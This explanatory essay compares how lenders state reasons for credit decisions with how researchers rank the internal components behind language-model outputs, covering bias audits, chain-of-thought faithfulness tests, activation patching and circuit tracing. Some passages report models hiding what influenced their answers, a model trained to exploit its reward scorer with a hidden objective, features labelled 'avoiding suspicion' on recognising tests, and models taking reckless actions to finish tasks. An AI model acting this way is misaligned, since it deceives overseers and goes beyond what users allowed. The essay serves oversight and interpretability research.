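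A lender could calculate the reasons for a decision itself and use a language model only to word them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, gave five models the profiles and three largest SHAP values of people who had received adverse decisions, including refused credit applicants. The models sometimes added plausible but false statements. Certain feature values triggered these errors, so groups where those values were more common received less accurate explanations. A more faithful model removed this difference. When the prompt disclosed protected attributes such as sex, some groups also received less explanation or a more negative tone, and withholding the attributes mostly fixed this.

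### The mortgage audit

The risk is greater when the model both decides and gives the reasons. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) audited four small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They started with real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all for homes in census tracts with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They then copied each application and changed only two fields, the tract's minority share and its income relative to the metropolitan area, using values from a majority-White tract in the same area with a similar relative income. The applicant's income, debts, loan and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same.

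The audit used 8,373 pairs of loan applications in five states. Each model had to approve or deny both versions in a pair and, if it denied one, choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government. With four variants of the instructions, the audit made 267,936 evaluations. Each comparison was in effect a single replacement with a rewritten prompt as the reference, so the text stayed natural.

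Three of the four models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in most of the 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic tracts in New York. Mistral-7B's decisions hardly differed between the two versions, but its reasons did. When it denied both versions of an application in the New York Hispanic-tract comparison, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It cited "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the White-tract versions.

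Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, cited credit history as a reason even though the prompt contained no credit information. It did so significantly more often for the minority-tract version in 7 of the 15 combinations. For Black tracts in Georgia, it cited credit history for 52.6% of applicants, compared with 45.9% when the tract was mostly White. Regulation B lets a lender state only factors that it actually considered, so a notice that repeated this reason would be inaccurate for either version.

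None of the nine reasons refers to the neighborhood. If a model's decision depended on the tract, the only options were "Other" or a reason that was not the real one. Earnest's drop-down menu had similar gaps. The audit doesn't establish that the models chose reasons in this way, but it does show that the neighborhood fields influenced reasons that supposedly described the applicant.

Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. Across the four models, "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations under the standard prompt, and in 35 under a prompt with instructions to make unbiased decisions that complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of 15 combinations when told to ignore neighborhood demographics.

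These effects may be larger or smaller at a working lender. The prompts lacked credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues also used one chat format instead of each model's own, tested no large commercial models, and had no human reviewer. Because tract income changed slightly along with the minority share, a small part of the difference could come from income.

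### Influences that go unmentioned

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such influences without choosing them in advance. A language model read sample applications and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers generated pairs of applications that differed in that factor and tested whether approvals changed. They flagged a factor if its effect was statistically significant and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

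On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.8 percentage points more often when the text presented them as proficient in English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. All the race and ethnicity effects the researchers flagged favored minority applicants, the reverse of the result in the mortgage audit. The two studies used different models and cues, so an auditor cannot assume that a bias found in one study will have the same direction in another. To test their procedure, the researchers instructed a model to secretly apply known biases, and the procedure caught 85% of them.

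In hint tests, researchers look for the same kind of omission in a simpler setting. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favors option B, and find the cases where it changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would miss most of them.

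The percentages depend heavily on the measurement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Earlier tests of DeepSeek-R1 found 39% with the six hints that Young reused, and 59% with the cues in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. Whether a model is asked about the hint also matters. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) found that 11 models almost never mentioned hints spontaneously but reported noticing them when asked.

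The broadest recent test moves the hint to places where an AI agent would encounter it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's political or ethical preferences. They put the same text in either the user's message or a tool result. The text either summarized the preference or contained raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

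The researchers required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models' reasoning included this statement less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B), and less often when the model had to infer the preference. If half of all answers match the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 80% of those, then 10% of all answers follow the preference without stating the decision. That share rises to 40% if the reasoning states the decision in 20% of the matching answers.

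The reasoning may sometimes omit the cue because the cue didn't affect the answer. Each question appeared with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match them about half the time. The actual match rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without any cue, but the cue may still have had no effect on some matching answers.

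Two other models also tried to detect when an answer had followed a preference. Reading the chain of thought helped the stronger one, GPT-5.6-Luna, when the cue was in the user's message, but gave it no detectable benefit when the cue came from a tool.

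## Ranking the internal components behind an output

Because written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, researchers also examine the calculations between the prompt and the answer.

Safety researchers care about these calculations because different mechanisms can produce the same output. A model may output a falsehood because its training data didn't include the truth, or because something in the prompt triggered a mechanism that overrides accurate information. More training data might fix the first problem but not the second. If developers can identify the mechanism, they can disable it, check whether retraining has removed it, or watch for it on prompts that their behavioral tests didn't cover.

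A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. These components add their outputs to a running total, which the model finally converts into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can use it here as we use log-odds in a credit model.

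### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching replaces an internal value with its value from another run. The standard procedure, as described by Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
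3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its stored value from the clean run.

If D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the component's score is

(D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

Suppose D is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, and restoring one attention head raises it to 2. The head's score is 6/8, or 0.75. Researchers repeat the third run for every component and rank the scores.

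They can also patch in the other direction by giving a component its corrupted value during the clean run and measuring what fraction of D's change is lost. The two directions can give completely different scores, as the table shows for two heads that jointly determine the answer.

| | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Remove one head from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 each | 0 each |
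| Both heads are needed | 0 each | 1 each |

Removal corresponds to single replacement and measures what a factor adds when it switches last, while restoration measures what it adds when it switches first. Baseline Shapley would average the two values and give each head 0.5 in both rows.

Unlike a credit model's inputs, components also feed into one another. If head A passes the city to head B, restoring either one can bring back "Paris", and both get full scores for the same effect. To separate them, researchers can patch a single edge (the connection between two components), such as the one from A to B, and leave A's other connections unchanged. The edges they keep to explain a behavior form a circuit.

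### The gradient shortcut

Patching every edge exactly is expensive. With 30,000 edges and 1,000 prompts, it takes about 60 million runs at two runs per edge and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

effect of a component ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient of the output with respect to that component

This takes two forward runs and one backward run per pair of prompts. The estimate fails when the output has leveled off. Suppose a component adds its value to the output, up to a maximum of 1, and that value is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Replacing the 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

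A variant based on integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. If the component's value falls evenly from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so it averages 1/3. The estimated fall in the output is then 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct.

Components' internal values rarely change evenly as the input does, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that averaging gradients can then rank components in the wrong order. For example, suppose an input α moves from 0 to 1 in even steps. One component has the value α and contributes 0.8 times that value, while another has the value α³ and contributes the square of that value. The second contributes more in total, 1 against 0.8, but the averaged gradients rank it lower, at 0.5 against 0.8. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each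 gradient by how far the component's value moved in that step, and prove that this gives the right order whenever the contributions add up. When they drew new samples of prompts, the circuits their method found overlapped with each other at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

### Graphs built on a replacement model

Heads and MLPs are large components that take part in many unrelated tasks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, break the calculation into smaller units, which researchers call features. To avoid confusion with a credit model's inputs, they are "internal features" here. The method works as follows:

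1. **Train a stand-in for the MLPs.** It reproduces their outputs from millions of internal features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers add back whatever the stand-in got wrong, as fixed error terms, and freeze the attention patterns. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output.
3. **Draw the graph.** An edge's weight is the sending feature's activity times a fixed connection strength, and the weights entering a feature add up to its total input, much as points add up on a scorecard.
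4. **Prune it.** A program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, directly or through other nodes.
5. **Group what remains.** People label the internal features and combine similar ones by hand.
6. **Test it.** The researchers suppress a group in the original model and see whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match is not evidence that the stand-in works like the original. Without them, the largest stand-in for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out those on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Until somebody does step 6, an attribution graph explains only the stand-in.

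The error terms also show how much of the output remains unexplained, because nobody can interpret them. Suppose 50% of the input to the output node comes from one internal feature, 10% directly from a word in the prompt, and 40% from error terms. If 80% of the feature's own input comes from that word and 20% from errors, the share of the output's input that traces back to the prompt is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the rest traces back to errors. Ameisen and colleagues report that the prompt's share was 0.61 in one example.

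They decide how far to prune using completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come from internal features or words rather than errors. Pruned nodes count as errors. The table shows the results for one prompt that asked for an acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
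| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are smaller still, with perhaps a dozen labeled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a math problem.

### The same choices under other names

| Choice in lending | Counterpart in a language model |
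|---|---|
| Applicants to compare with | The corrupted prompt, or the average, noise or zeros that replace a component's value |
| Rule for dividing joint effects | Restoring or removing, and the exact effect or a gradient estimate |
| Reason codes | Heads, neurons, internal features or groups made by hand |
| Room for four reasons | The threshold for keeping edges or nodes |
| Accuracy test | The faithfulness score, the share of the model's behavior that the circuit reproduces |

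Zhang and Nanda tested the first choice on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified by hand the attention heads that the small model GPT-2 uses for this task, including three "name movers" that copy the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", patching found at most one of the three. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every version of the method found all three. Patching can credit a component only for information that differs between the two prompts, just as a feature of a loan application gets no credit when the applicant and the reference match on it.

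Replacing a real name with random noise caused a problem like the one with the artificial applicants. On clean prompts, the name mover heads directed 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%, so they were no longer working normally. One head that helps with the task appeared to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar word whenever possible.

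The scale used to measure the output also affects which components are detected. One head in GPT-2 lowers the score of the right answer. The corrupted prompt had already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The effect was −0.022, just short of the −0.027 needed for detection. Measuring logit differences, which can fall below zero, did detect the head.

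How to group internal features is less settled than how to choose reason codes. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no internal feature was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the stand-in model grew. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tried produced all the groups they needed.

### What a faithfulness score measures

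To score a circuit, researchers keep its components and replace everything else:

faithfulness = (D circuit − D with everything replaced) / (D full model − D with everything replaced)

This resembles the sufficiency test for credit reasons. A score of 1, or 100%, means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference.

The hand-made circuit for the "John and Mary" task originally scored 87% on a simpler version of this ratio. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the circuit with other reasonable settings. They replaced edges instead of whole components, took the replacement values from a single prompt instead of an average, and replaced values at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

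A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The ratio of the averages is 90%, but the average of the two ratios is 112.5%. Averaging the ratios can also produce absurd values when the full model's difference on a prompt is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 and 0.07 for circuits in two other models. Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores on single prompts mostly reflect how the ratio is defined, not a failure of the circuit, but this doesn't explain why changing the replacement method changes the typical score.

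Miller and colleagues also used a tiny network whose algorithm was known exactly because a program had written its weights. At each position, the network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the calculation. Whether the edge belongs to the true circuit therefore depends on the kind of replacement. Once the researchers used the same kind to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

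### Numbers from a benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods on fixed tasks and prompts. It scored circuits of many sizes and averaged how far their faithfulness was from 1, so lower is better in the first three columns below. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a method ranks a random edge inside that circuit above a random edge outside it; random guessing would give 0.5.

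| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of edges | **0.02** | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | **0.07** | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | **0.78** |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.03 | **0.02** | 0.08 | 0.71 |
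| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The better methods clearly beat random scores. But exact patching, which the others approximate, did badly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on too few examples. They add that the effect of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. If the second explanation is right, more accurate estimates of single effects won't necessarily produce better circuits.

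Changing the replacement values moved GPT-2's score from 0.03 to 0.29. The test filled in values from the corrupted prompt, so it favored methods that did the same. On the known circuit, average values did slightly better than values from the corrupted prompt.

In a later competition run by the benchmark's organizers, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

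### Many circuits for one behavior

More than one explanation can have a perfect faithfulness score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behavior perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways on average. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

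The result proves that the usual criteria can accept incompatible explanations, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a language model. Networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns many tasks, so it may also have fewer. The researchers also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. This shows that a circuit can perform the task alone, but several circuits in the same network could each do so, just as either of the two redundant instructions would be enough to get an answer in French.

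In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured instability directly in language models. They resampled the prompts 100 times and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two. The average was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

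Settings mattered even more. On one task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two configurations produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model about 20% of the time, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them. On the names task, the same model's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% or more of the prompts, so disagreement among them is weak evidence about whether more accurate circuits would agree.

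Rewording the prompt can also change the circuit. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 matched verbs to their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Méloux and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase this task, and they averaged scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which would hide such a split. A safety team that finds the circuit for a harmful behavior under one wording therefore can't assume that disabling it will stop the behavior under another.

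### How far the comparison with lending holds

Safety researchers have some advantages over lenders. They can set any internal value and see what happens, train a model to have a known fault, and repeat an experiment on thousands of prompts. A lender could run similar experiments on its model's inputs, but it usually just computes the attributions and sends the letter.

Ranking internal features is harder in other ways. A credit model may have hundreds of features, while the stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, of which about 235 were active at each token. A credit feature also has a definition, whereas people have to guess what an internal feature represents. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled some features even in simple addition. They thought one represented any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9.

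No rule defines the principal cause of a language model's output, whereas Regulation B at least narrows a lender's choice of reasons. Interpretability researchers disagree on whether to look for components that support a behavior or for any that strongly affect it, and Mueller and colleagues provide a separate score for each goal. While a lender explaining a refusal should leave out factors that helped the applicant, a researcher studying a harmful answer may care most about a safeguard that was active but too weak to prevent it.

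The claims also differ in scope, because an adverse action notice explains one past decision, while a safety claim usually covers outputs that nobody has seen yet.

Conflicts of interest also arise in ranking internal components, because a laboratory that sells a model picks the prompts, the method and the examples for its safety report. Outsiders can repeat such work only if they have access to the model's internal values. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs, but the library works on open-weight models, not on Claude.

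### The optimists and the sceptics

The optimists' best evidence is that interventions often work as predicted. For the prompt "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues' graph had one path for the sum's last digit and another for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the wrong last digit but is about the right size. Across many pairs of internal features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing one feature actually changed the other.

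Blind audits test whether such methods help people who don't know the answer. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and other groups try to discover how. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scored its responses during training. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, without access to its internals or training data. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a ranking of components adds, because the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model. For much the same reason, a reader commenting on Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* wanted to see circuit tracing tried in hard audits of this kind.

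These validations are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppressed whole groups of internal features and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Predictions were fairly good one layer later but much worse over many layers. The case studies also avoided prompts where the important step was choosing which earlier words to attend to, because the graphs take attention patterns as given. When a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text but not why the model picked it.

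The researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. They could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This failure matters for safety because attackers often use unusual text, where the stand-in model is likely to be least accurate.

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that if the goal is to predict and control a model, several explanations may work equally well. A developer who wants to stop a behavior can accept any circuit whose removal reliably stops it. That isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether a false answer was deceptive, because two circuits that predict the same outputs could support opposite conclusions.

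### What one laboratory does in practice

In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic uses internal evidence mainly to follow up on behavior. One card lists monitoring internal features as a follow-up to cases where the model had left out important information. Anthropic says it "experimented with" several methods, including attribution graphs, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

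*White-Box Interpretability* describes internal features of Claude Mythos Preview with labels such as "avoiding suspicion", and reports that gradient attributions identified the causally important ones. Gradient attribution is a shortcut like attribution patching, so its results need to be checked by intervention. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic did intervene on a related question. Anthropic suppressed internal signs that the model had recognized a test without mentioning it, and looked for changes in behavior.

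In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the models sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". An active internal feature with a matching label would support the weaker claim that the model represents the action as a violation. To show that this representation affects what the model does, researchers would need to intervene on it.

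Behavior still seems to matter more in the overall judgment. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Matching the evidence to the use

| Evidence | Use it can support |
|---|---|
| A ranking or graph alone | Generating hypotheses |
| An intervention in the original model has the predicted effect | Debugging that output |
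| The effect recurs with new prompts, wordings and replacements | Monitoring or disabling a known mechanism, within the range tested |
| Blind audits find planted faults at a known rate | Treating a clean audit as some evidence of safety |

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use their graphs for the first purpose. The second requires running the intervention, because the impossibility theorem rules out inferring a component's local effect from many kinds of attribution. Most circuits currently fall short of the third because they change so much with the sample and the wording.

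Certifying that a model is safe requires an estimate of what the audit missed. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault, and audits find 75% of planted faults and never raise a false alarm. If audits find real faults just as often, a clean audit lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.7%. If they find real faults only half as often, the chance falls only to 6.5%. Nobody knows how often audits find real faults, and developers design planted ones to have a clear description that an auditor can recognize.
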